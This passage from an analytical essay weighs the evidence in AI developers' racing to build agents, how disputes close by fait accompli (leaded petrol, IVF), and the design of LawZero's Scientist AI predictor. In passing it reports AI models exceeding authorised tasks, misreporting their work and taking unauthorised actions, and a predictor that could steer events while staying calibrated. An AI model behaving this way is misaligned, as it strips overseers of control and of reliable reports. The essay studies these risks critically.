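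Fudenberg and Koh also found that a low risk of disaster lets racing go on forever, whereas a high risk rules it out. If real companies behave like that, their racing is evidence that they don't think disaster is very likely, but not evidence that they are right.

### The evidence in a choice made under pressure

Bayes' rule can show how much competition weakens the evidence. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that building agents is wise, and thinks developers have some insight into whether it is. Under competitive pressure, developers would build agents with probability 0.99 if it is wise and 0.95 if it is not. Seeing them build would raise the observer's confidence to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%. Without pressure, developers might build with probability 0.9 if it is wise and 0.3 if it is not, and seeing them build would raise the observer's confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

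| | Credence if developers build | Credence if developers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Under pressure (0.99 and 0.95) | 51% | 17% |
| No pressure (0.9 and 0.3) | 75% | 12.5% |

Adding more developers hardly raises the observer's credence. If five of them built under pressure, and the observer could treat their decisions as independent evidence, the credence would still reach only about 55%.

Even a well-meaning developer could have a 0.95 probability of building when building is unwise. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, defended Anthropic's strategy with a rough calculation. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only about 60% when a competitor does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. Like Amodei's case for founding Anthropic, the calculation leaves out a world where nobody builds, so a developer who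 relies on it will build even if that world would be better.

Under pressure, an observer learns much more when developers hold back than when they build. Developers hold back with probability 0.01 if building is wise and 0.05 if it is not, so restraint is five times as likely if building is unwise. Seeing it lowers the observer's credence that building is wise from 50% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%. On these numbers, restraint would be slightly more informative without pressure, but building would be informative too. Under pressure, the observer learns almost nothing except on the rare occasions when developers hold back.

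The 17% depends on the ratio between two very small probabilities, and nobody has measured either. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that a developer holds back for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of chips. The probability of restraint is then about 4% if building is wise and 8% if it is not, and the credence falls only to about 34%. If that chance is 20%, the credence barely falls, to 46%.

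### The delays of 2026

Two leading developers withheld or delayed a model in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Neither company stopped building agents, so neither decision is a reason to lower one's credence that building them is wise to 17%. Anthropic's delay counts at most against a narrower claim, that it would have been wise to start training the next model in November with the precautions the company then had. Amodei gave roughly that reason himself, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and better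 security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy. He added that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics thought it was very little. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project had estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. In the same post, Lifland expected more from a second measure, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. The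 size of the sacrifice matters here because a company might make a small one for many different reasons.

Some of those reasons have little to do with danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, noted that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before. A newly listed company may want to look responsible to regulators, although its new shareholders may dislike a delay. One LessWrong reader asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and need its computers for the next stage anyway. Another reader thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. RogerDearnaley suspected that American companies had become less worried about Chinese ones catching up, which would mean they had less to lose by slowing down now.

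Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related suspicion in September, when Amodei first called for the whole industry to slow down. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown that binds everyone, because it stays ahead. This explains Amodei's proposals for legislation better than it explains the November delay, which Anthropic imposed only on itself.

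Amodei argues that careful practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. If he is right, Anthropic has a competitive reason for restraint, so its restraint is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, just as a company's decision to build AI is weak evidence that building it is wise when competition also rewards building. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race faster as well as to behave better, and he considers their best current safety practices far from adequate.

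OpenAI had more specific reasons for shelving its model. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and how well it reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it would go beyond a request without asking for further directions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

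An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. A company that cared only about its customers might have shelved it too, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks about risks to everyone else. The timing suggests other motives. OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced new pressure to be accountable for their models. It may also have been short of computing power, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by holding back a new model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported earlier that month that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for the existing Astra model was so high.

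The test results are better evidence than OpenAI's decision to act on them. If a more persistent agent was also harder to keep within its instructions, that supports a technical claim about how agents behave as they improve, though the evidence comes from a single model. Once an observer has accounted for the results, the decision adds little, and counting both in full would count the same evidence twice.

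The same applies to the pauses of the previous summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, along with early signs that the first Astra model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. Anthropic paused some of its training after Claude had taken unauthorised actions, and Axios reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Outsiders already knew about the incidents. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November, so that decision could in principle reflect something only the company knew. But Anthropic gave up fairly little by delaying and could have had any of several motives, so the decision seems to justify at most a modest change in credence about the next model.

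### When any one of several actors can go ahead

Adoption would be misleading even if developers felt no pressure and cared only about the common good. Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. If building agents is unwise and five developers judge the matter independently, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them builds. If they followed a majority vote instead, they would build only if three or more were wrong, which has about a 6% chance of happening.

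What an observer should conclude depends on how much is known about the whole group. Suppose each developer builds with probability 0.8 if it is wise and 0.2 if it is not, and the observer again starts at 50%:

| What the observer learns | Credence that building is wise |
|---|---|
| One developer, picked in advance, built | 80% |
| At least one of the five built | 60% |
| Exactly one of the five built and four declined | 1.5% |
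| All five built, each judging independently | 99.9% |

The news that somebody has built agents is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds. If the other four considered building them and declined, the five decisions together are strong evidence against building. The last row requires independent judgements, so it doesn't describe what the leading companies did. Those that followed the first were under competitive pressure, so their decisions were closer to the 0.99 and 0.95 of the earlier calculation than to four more independent judgements.

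Developers also read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes are likely to coincide, which weakens the curse. If all five always made the same mistake together, the chance that at least one built would be 20% instead of 67%. Their agreement would also be no stronger evidence than one developer's opinion.

The number of actors can be large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could not have built a leading model. But if all 72 had been able to, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one did so would have been about 97%. The paper also argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy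 would also hide decisions not to go ahead, which are the ones an observer most needs to know about.

### Whether AI is on a good branch

Early choices can also influence later ones, so that a design stays dominant because it got ahead and not because it was better. Economists call this path dependence. The standard example comes from Paul David's 1985 paper *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew how to use them. In David's account, this kept the layout in place long after jamming had stopped being a problem, although the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was faster.

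W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that a market can end up with the worse of two technologies even when every customer chooses sensibly. Suppose an agent is worth 10 to the first customer and a tool is worth 8. Each agent sold pays for improvements that add 1 to the value of later agents, and each tool sold pays for improvements that add 2 to the value of later tools. The first customer buys an agent. The second can choose between an agent worth 11 and a tool still worth 8, so they buy an agent too, as does everyone after them. After ten sales, an agent is worth 20. If the same ten customers had bought tools, a tool would be worth 28, but nobody can observe this because no tools were sold.

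The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought such cases were much rarer than David and Arthur suggested. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the evidence on typewriters. They found that the main study in favour of the Dvorak layout, a wartime test by the US Navy, was badly designed. August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, had apparently helped to run the test. A more careful test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that if a better technology is available and people know it, somebody can make money by getting customers to switch, for instance by lending them the new machines or paying for their training.

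In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separated outcomes that people regret only in hindsight from outcomes that people could have improved on with what they knew at the time. They accepted that the first kind is common but doubted that anyone had found a clear case of the second. If agents turned out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen, building them would still have been a reasonable decision.

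Their general argument is less reassuring about agents than about keyboards. People will pay for a faster keyboard because they benefit from it themselves. If the main advantage of tools over agents is a lower risk to strangers, customers have little reason to pay for the switch and no entrepreneur can profit from arranging it. The market could then stay with agents indefinitely, even if everyone knew that tools were better overall.

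In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner asks whether AI is on "a good branch of the tech tree". Researchers have followed one branch from the early GPT models to chatbots, reasoning models and agents, mostly through many small and medium-sized improvements. She asks how far it can take them before they have to go back and try another. When she spoke, problems such as made-up answers and poor reliability were reasons for doubt. Agents now complete longer tasks, which suggests that the branch had further to go, but this progress doesn't show whether the branch is better for people than one that nobody explored.

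Toner also mentions a mechanism like Arthur's. Developers can train future systems on data from real use, so a design that people adopt improves faster and attracts more users. An agent's records of long tasks are particularly useful for training the next agent. She expects strong commercial incentives to lead to very autonomous systems by default, if they are technically possible and nobody intervenes significantly.

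One reason to think AI is less locked in than typewriters were is that agents and chatbots start from the same kind of pretrained model. A developer who wanted to go back to tools could keep that model, which is the most expensive part, and remove the software that lets it act. Going back would be harder for customers, since many have reorganised their work around agents. Lock-in also complicates estimates of the cost of forgoing agents. They measure the cost of turning back now, which may be much higher than the cost of choosing differently in 2023 would have been.

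## How disputes end when one side's design is simply built

Once companies had reorganised their work around agents, far fewer people followed the argument over whether anyone should build them. Scholars who study science call the end of a controversy its "closure", whether or not anybody answered the question in dispute. A dispute can close because one side did what it proposed, leaving the other with nothing to prevent. This is closure by fait accompli, and it differs from the more familiar ways controversies end.

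### How controversies close

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1978–1982 project in which more than 30 scholars examined how scientific controversies end. Engelhardt and Caplan (1987) edited the resulting book, *Scientific Controversies*. Its main cases were the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power. In all four, people disagreed about ethics, money and politics as well as facts.

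The philosopher Tom Beauchamp wrote the first chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987). He treats closure as an outcome that many processes can produce. He notes that the ordinary word covers both a final resolution and an ending that stops short of resolution or truth, and he distinguishes five senses of it. The table follows Vallverdú's summary in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005) and adds what each ending might have looked like in the dispute over tools and agents.

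| Closure by | How the controversy ends | With tools and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | One side produces an argument or finding that settles the question | Experiments show that agents are as safe as tools |
| Consensus | The people involved accept some results as good enough, without a decisive argument | Most researchers come to think the risk acceptable |
| Procedure | People complete a process that they designed beforehand to end the dispute | A regulator hears both sides and licenses agents |
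| Natural death | People lose interest and turn to other problems | Researchers drop the subject before anyone builds an agent |
| Negotiation | The parties make a deal that each can accept | Developers build agents but keep human approval for risky actions |

Ernan McMullin, a philosopher of science, classified the endings of disputes by their causes. In *The Rational and the Social*, McMullin (1981) had already separated epistemic factors, such as evidence, which bear on whether a claim is true, from non-epistemic ones, such as political interests. In the 1987 book, he called an ending "resolution" if epistemic factors brought it about and "closure" if non-epistemic factors did, such as a new law. He called it "abandonment" if the participants forgot the controversy or died. McMullin's "closure" is narrower than the usual sense, which includes all three.

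Even people who agree on the facts of a controversy can find it hard to tell whether it was resolved or merely closed. Martin and Richards (1995) give two accounts of how the chemist Linus Pauling lost a dispute over vitamin C. Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more a day could control cancer or relieve its symptoms. The Mayo Clinic completed two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. On the first account, the trials refuted Pauling. On the second, the researchers designed the trials around their own theory of how a cancer drug should work, and the dispute ended because Pauling's opponents denied him a professional platform and blocked further trials.

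Disputes about technology can also end because people change the question. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, call this closure by redefinition of the problem, with the air-filled bicycle tyre as their example. Its makers first offered it as a cure for vibration, but many cyclists thought it ugly, and sporting riders didn't mind the vibration. Then riders with air tyres began to win races, and people came to see the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how to go faster. They stopped treating its looks as a reason to reject it.

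Pinch and Bijker contrast this with rhetorical closure, in which someone simply announces that a problem no longer exists. In one of their examples, an advertisement for a low bicycle called the Facile promised "almost absolute safety". *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later discussion of their theory, concedes that closure may be no more than "a cessation of further decision".

### Where the fait accompli fits

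The dispute over agents did not end in any of Beauchamp's five ways. No experiment showed that agents were as safe as tools, no regulator heard the two sides before the first agents went on sale, and the critics made no deal with the developers. Natural death comes closest, since many people turned to other problems, but they did so because developers had already built agents, not because the subject had become boring.

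The dispute was arguably both abandoned and redefined. Developers stopped asking whether anyone should build agents and started asking how to build them safely. Karnofsky had wanted a person to review each action beforehand, but researchers now ask how to monitor agents while they work.

Even someone who thinks agents were a mistake has reason to want an answer to the new question, but that answer can't replace an answer to the old one. Monitoring might cut the damage from agents by 90% and still leave them more dangerous than tools. Or it might not cut the damage at all, and agents could still be well worth having because the damage was always small.

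Building agents also made it harder to keep objecting to them. The sociologist Bruno Latour argued that controversies close when one side has gathered so many allies that dissent becomes too difficult. In 2012 a critic of agents had to persuade some researchers, but by 2026 that critic also had to persuade the companies that depend on agents, along with their staff and shareholders. These groups could stand in the critic's way without having won any argument about agents.

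In 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues still argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Vallverdú's account allows for such continued disagreement, because he treats a large controversy as a set of smaller ones among researchers, evaluators, politicians and the public. Each can end at a different time and in a different way, so a university or parliament can still be debating agents when a company's product teams no longer are.

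Vallverdú's main example is the sweetener saccharin, whose discovery in 1878 threatened the sugar industry. Several European governments banned it on health grounds, though many also had sugar revenue to protect. They allowed it during the First World War, when sugar was scarce, banned it again afterwards, and allowed it again during the Second World War. In 1923 the chemist Ettore Molinari remarked that saccharin had apparently stopped being harmful during the war, and he expected obliging scientists to prove it toxic again. Arguments about its safety went on until 2000. Each change in the law settled whether people could buy saccharin, but none depended on a discovery about its effects on the body.

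### What the outcome shows

When one side ends a dispute by building its design, the outcome shows who was able to build it and had a reason to. The two sides of the dispute over agents were unequal in this respect, since a single developer could end the argument by building an agent. That step could not be undone, whereas the supporters of tools would have had to win repeatedly. Even if all the leading companies had kept to tools in 2023, any of them could have reopened the question in 2024.

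The outcome also helps in judging people's forecasts, although correctly predicting adoption is only modest evidence that a forecaster is right about other matters. It shows that agents are feasible, but not that capable tools were infeasible, because building one design does not mean developers tried to build the other and failed.

The outcome doesn't show that anyone answered the objections to agents. To answer Karnofsky's claim that tools are far safer, someone would have to show that people rarely catch bad plans, that monitoring catches them just as well, or that the benefits of speed outweigh the harm. All of these may be true, but a developer can sell agents without showing any of them.

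### Silence and agreement

The philosopher Daniel Cohen (2022) argues in *You Cannot Judge an Argument by its Closure* that the end of an argument should not be treated as a verdict, because arguments that reach the same end state can deserve different assessments. In his simplest example, a student in a logic exam makes two invalid steps that happen to cancel out and reaches the right conclusion.

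In another of his cases, a parent tells a child to go to bed because Santa Claus is watching. The child objects that staying up late isn't naughty, since the parent does it all the time. The parent replies that the naughty part is disobeying one's parents, and the child goes to bed. The parent has answered the objection and persuaded the child with premises the child accepts. Yet the parent doesn't believe in Santa Claus, and neither of them has learned anything.

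Cohen's last cases are about people who don't speak. He imagines a professor who calls only on the men in a seminar. The men happen to raise every point that the women would have made, and the women leave satisfied. Cohen thinks the professor has still wronged the women and that this makes the argument worse, but a critic who had only the transcript could not tell, because it would look the same as one from a fair discussion.

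The quiet after agents spread is ambiguous in the same way. Some critics may have changed their minds. Others may have taken jobs at AI companies, decided they could do more good by working on monitoring, or given up. Someone would have to ask the critics to find out how many of them the arguments persuaded. Most of the people agents now affect never took part, because the early argument took place in emails and on a few websites.

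Cohen thinks the way a dispute ends can still be evidence. In his view, everyone's satisfaction is a fairly good sign of a good argument, provided that "everyone" includes bystanders and people who had no chance to speak. His point also applies to the winning side. Agents spread partly because of competitive pressure, but that is no reason to think the arguments for them were bad. Gwern's case that agents would outperform tools is no stronger or weaker than it was in 2016, except where new evidence bears on it.

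### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops car engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil sold it under the name Ethyl. In 1924 accidents at refineries poisoned workers, some of whom became violently insane before they died, and several American cities and states banned the fuel.

The US Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925 to determine whether the manufacture, distribution or use of leaded petrol raised "a public health question", according to the full title of the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, spoke first after the officials' opening remarks.

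The companies presented the deaths as a refinery safety problem. Frank Howard of Standard Oil argued that petrol diluted the compound by more than 1,000 to 1, so the average person was in no danger. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and expert on industrial poisons, disagreed. She said there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, and chemists knew of several alternatives.

The companies redefined the problem in the way Pinch and Bijker describe, replacing "Should petrol contain lead?" with "How can workers handle lead safely?" The second question had a useful answer, and manufacturers made their factories safer by adopting stricter precautions, but this did not protect people who breathed exhaust fumes every day.

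The conference asked for a committee of experts, which had less than eight months to report. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol at that time. They relied mainly on tests of 252 drivers and garage workers, and warned that much wider use might create hazards their study could not detect. They therefore urged the government to continue the research.

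It would have been reasonable to stop arguing here for a while if the research had continued. The government did not follow the advice, and for decades most studies came from scientists paid by the industry. Rosner and Markowitz found that officials and scientists had come under pressure in the 1920s to play down the dangers in order to protect the growing car and petrochemical industries. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history*, 50 years passed before challenges from scientists, courts or regulators had any influence.

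By the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead. Its widespread use taught people surprisingly little about its effects, partly because so few independent scientists were studying them. It was also hard to find unexposed people for comparison. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical expert, found lead in people who had no special contact with it and took this to be natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that such levels were typical but not natural. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would in an unpolluted world. The more widely a technology spreads, the harder it may be to find anyone it hasn't affected.

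In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than children with less. By then many new American cars needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned their exhaust. Researchers could now compare the fall in leaded petrol with changes in people's blood. Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in petrol fell by about half, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

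Evidence of harm was therefore not the only reason for the change, since the converters would have required unleaded petrol even if lead had been harmless to people. But the measurements, not the converters, are the reason to call leaded petrol a mistake from the start.

While the dispute over leaded petrol was closed, people also forgot that it had happened. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, wrote in 1985 that most public health experts thought the dispute had begun in the 1970s. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the newspaper had covered bans in the 1920s. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* notes that most historians took the fuel's technical and commercial success more or less for granted, and that few mentioned how many other possibilities the researchers had.

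### In vitro fertilisation

Later evidence mostly favoured the people who went ahead with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In the early 1970s the bioethicist Leon Kass and the theologian Paul Ramsey argued that nobody could know beforehand whether this would damage the child, who could not consent to the experiment. Others objected to destroying embryos or to separating conception from sex. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work of Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe. They found private money, and in July 1978 one of their patients gave birth to Louise Brown, the first IVF baby.

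Louise Brown's birth showed that IVF could produce a healthy baby, but it provided very little evidence about how often IVF would harm children. Even if the procedure had seriously harmed half of the children conceived through it, the first would have had an even chance of being healthy. Smaller risks take far more births to detect. If 6% of other children and 7% of IVF children have a birth defect, researchers need about 9,500 children in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

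Studies of that size eventually became possible. In 2012 Michael Davies and colleagues published an analysis of 308,974 births in South Australia, about 6,200 of which followed assisted conception. Birth defects affected 8.3% of the babies in that group and 5.8% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the parents, such as the mother's age, the extra risk from standard IVF was small and could have been due to chance. The extra risk remained statistically significant for a later variant in which doctors inject a single sperm into the egg.

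Doctors often transferred several embryos at once to raise the chance of pregnancy. Follow-up studies also found that this led to many twins and triplets, and therefore to many premature births. Many clinics now transfer one embryo at a time. The record supports the judgement that IVF is reasonably safe, but clinics corrected some problems only because somebody had counted them.

Countries differed in how well they tracked IVF treatments. Britain set up an authority that licenses clinics and has kept a register of treatments since 1991. Parliament had changed the question from whether doctors should offer IVF to how they should offer it, but the register produced evidence that could count against the earlier decision to allow it. In the United States, the federal board that had to approve research on IVF lapsed in 1980, and the government funded no such research for more than a decade. Private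 clinics went on treating patients, but the refusal to fund research left Americans with less information about the practice.

No follow-up study could settle the objection to destroying embryos. *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions* (1987), a chapter in the Engelhardt and Caplan volume, describes American discussions of IVF and abortion as impossible to understand without the country's social, political and religious history. The dispute over destroying embryos has never fully closed. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics there suspended treatment until the legislature gave clinics legal protection.

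Whether Edwards and Steptoe were right to try IVF in 1978 depends on what they knew at the time from animal studies and laboratory embryos, and on whether parents may accept such a risk for a future child, not on whether the children turned out to be healthy.

Leaded petrol in the late 1930s and IVF in the early 1990s had both overcome early opposition, had many satisfied customers and were spreading. Nothing in their sales showed that leaded petrol was lowering children's intelligence while IVF was mostly harmless. People learned this by comparing those affected by each technology with those affected less or not at all.

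### When a closed dispute has authority

One reply is that people have to stop arguing at some point. A researcher who spends a year on whether anyone should have built agents can't spend that year on how to monitor them. Agents are already at work, so somebody has to write rules for them without waiting for philosophers to agree. On this view, people should treat the dispute as closed for practical purposes, even if nobody won it.

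Medicine offers some support for acting without agreement. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) argues that doctors need not reach a consensus before they limit life-sustaining treatment, and that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision. Guidelines can accept that professionals disagree. A government could likewise regulate agents without deciding whether it was wise to build them. Companies would have to follow its rules, but they could do so without believing that the critics had been wrong.

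People have some reason to accept the result of a fair procedure even when they dislike it, because their objections were heard. They have no such reason when a developer builds one side's design before the dispute is settled. Formal procedures don't always resolve disputes either. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, studied a conference on liver transplants that the US National Institutes of Health had organised to produce a consensus. They concluded that the programme served to contain controversies rather than resolve them.

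The reply "We have already built agents" is strongest when reopening the dispute could not change any decision that people still have to make. That is close to true of whether OpenAI should have released its first agent. But the old objections apply in full when a company is deciding whether to give next year's more capable agent access to a bank's systems. The existence of agents is a reason to govern them, but a much weaker reason to build the next ones.

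Moving on is also easier to justify when someone independent keeps measuring the consequences and has the power to reopen the question. The 1926 committee recommended roughly that kind of monitoring for leaded petrol, and for IVF Britain later arranged both the monitoring and the power to reopen the question. With such arrangements, people can give the dispute much less attention without assuming that the first decision was right.

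Reviewing a system only after it is deployed can reward whoever acts first. A system might bring its builder a gain of 30 and everyone else a loss of 50. Reviewers would reject it before deployment because the total is −20. If the builder skips that review, customers come to depend on the system, and removing it later would leave everyone 60 worse off in total than if it had never existed. Reviewers should then keep it, since −20 is better than −60. The builder gains 30 by avoiding a review that would have stopped the system, and other companies can see that this works.

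The reviewers can avoid this without removing the system by deciding separately whether to keep it and who should bear its costs. If they keep it but make the builder pay the 50 it costs others, the builder ends up with −20 and would have done better to wait. If the builder pays nothing and the only argument for keeping the system is a dependence that the builder created, moving on merely rewards whoever acted first.

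A builder can be charged for harm only if someone can trace the harm to its source and the builder can pay. Even tracing the harm was difficult with leaded petrol. The lead Needleman measured in children's teeth could have come from petrol, old paint or water pipes, and testing a tooth could not show how much of its lead any one company had sold.

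## How Scientist AI is designed to predict without acting

People can keep working on a design after it has lost a dispute. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a highly capable AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that philanthropic backers gave it $40 million.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which describes the system without equations. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a mathematical account of its central component, the Predictor, and argued that training is unlikely to make the Predictor dangerous. Bengio and his co-authors hope that scientists will use the system in research and that companies will use it to check what their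 agents are about to do.

The main worry behind Scientist AI is "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that no developer specified. As Bengio argued about the incidents of 2026, models may pick it up by imitating people or being rewarded for pleasing raters. Scientist AI uses neither kind of training.

### Removing goals and limiting actions

The 2025 proposal breaks agency into three parts. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent. *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning. *Intelligence* is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one should prevent them. They try to remove goal-directedness and also restrict affordances,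 in case one measure fails.

The Predictor's only output is a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back 0.05. The Predictor has only one right answer, given its data and starting assumptions, whereas a chatbot could answer the same question in countless ways, some more flattering or persuasive than others. Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, would have searched for the best action and left a person only to take it.

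### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the source texts into two kinds of record. It records direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts. It records almost everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Contextualisation records only that the society wrote this in 2025, which is true. Remarks that make no claim about the world, such as "Hello!", can be recorded in the same way.

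Contextualising the dataset is supposed to stop the Predictor from imitating people. A language model learns to continue text, so a story about a machine that schemes to avoid being switched off teaches it to write like that machine. LawZero cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text which mentions bad behaviour makes AIs more likely to reproduce it. A contextualised dataset presents the story as something somebody wrote, and the Predictor is meant to explain why they wrote it.

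The Predictor also has to estimate whether claims are true. For every record of the form "A claimed X", the design requires "X is true" to be among the possible explanations. Suppose three laboratories report that a drug lowers blood pressure, and that laboratories report this 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is not. If the odds start even, each independent report multiplies them by 4, so three reports bring them to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three laboratories copied one press release, they count as a single report and the probability is only 80%. The records include sources and dates, so the Predictor could learn to tell these cases apart. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make a similar point in *The Scientist AI* about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The Predictor would learn more about the people who make such claims, but would not necessarily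 treat the claims as true.

The Predictor might not learn to treat "X is true" as meaning that X is true. Outside mathematics and the sciences, its data would consist almost entirely of claims, and where most sources share a bias, "experts would say X" might explain those claims as well as X being true would. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually give a shorter explanation, because one fact can account for claims, measurements and predictions in many different settings. They treat this as an assumption to test by experiment. For instance, researchers could check whether the Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation, and whether it gives different answers about what is true and what people say.

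### What the Predictor learns to estimate

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a prior P₀, a probability distribution over possible causal models of the world that favours those with short descriptions. They then condition it on a dataset Dₙ of n records. The resulting posterior, Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), is the probability that statement y is true if x is true, given the data.

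Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly for a sizeable dataset, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it. Training minimises a score J(Q), which must be zero when Q gives the same answer as Pₙ to every query and positive otherwise. More computation should bring Q closer to Pₙ, and more data should bring Pₙ closer to the truth. According to the 2025 proposal, current systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

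The authors call such a Predictor "honest" in a narrow sense. Its answers are calibrated, so statements it gives a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time. Its answers also do not depend on what will happen once someone reads them. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because its data may be poor or its approximation rough.

For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of them. The system can also show the statements to the user as an explanation. In 2012 Yudkowsky and Armstrong objected that a tool that chooses how to explain its plan is optimising what the user thinks. The Explainer partly answers this objection because its statements are scored in training by how much they improve the predictions, not by how readers respond.

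### Consequence invariance

An accurate forecaster can be dangerous if it can make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who could guarantee a correct forecast by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Scientist AI is designed to prevent this through "consequence invariance", which means training never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause.

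The rule forbids some procedures that look harmless. If LawZero trained ten versions of the Predictor, published forecasts from each for a month and kept the version with the best record, it would favour accuracy, but also any version whose forecasts tended to cause the events they predicted. Under the rule, developers have to choose between versions using only the fixed dataset. They can include what happened afterwards, as ordinary records, in a larger dataset for a later training run.

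Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the probability the Predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore steer the number toward 10 without losing accuracy, by publishing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

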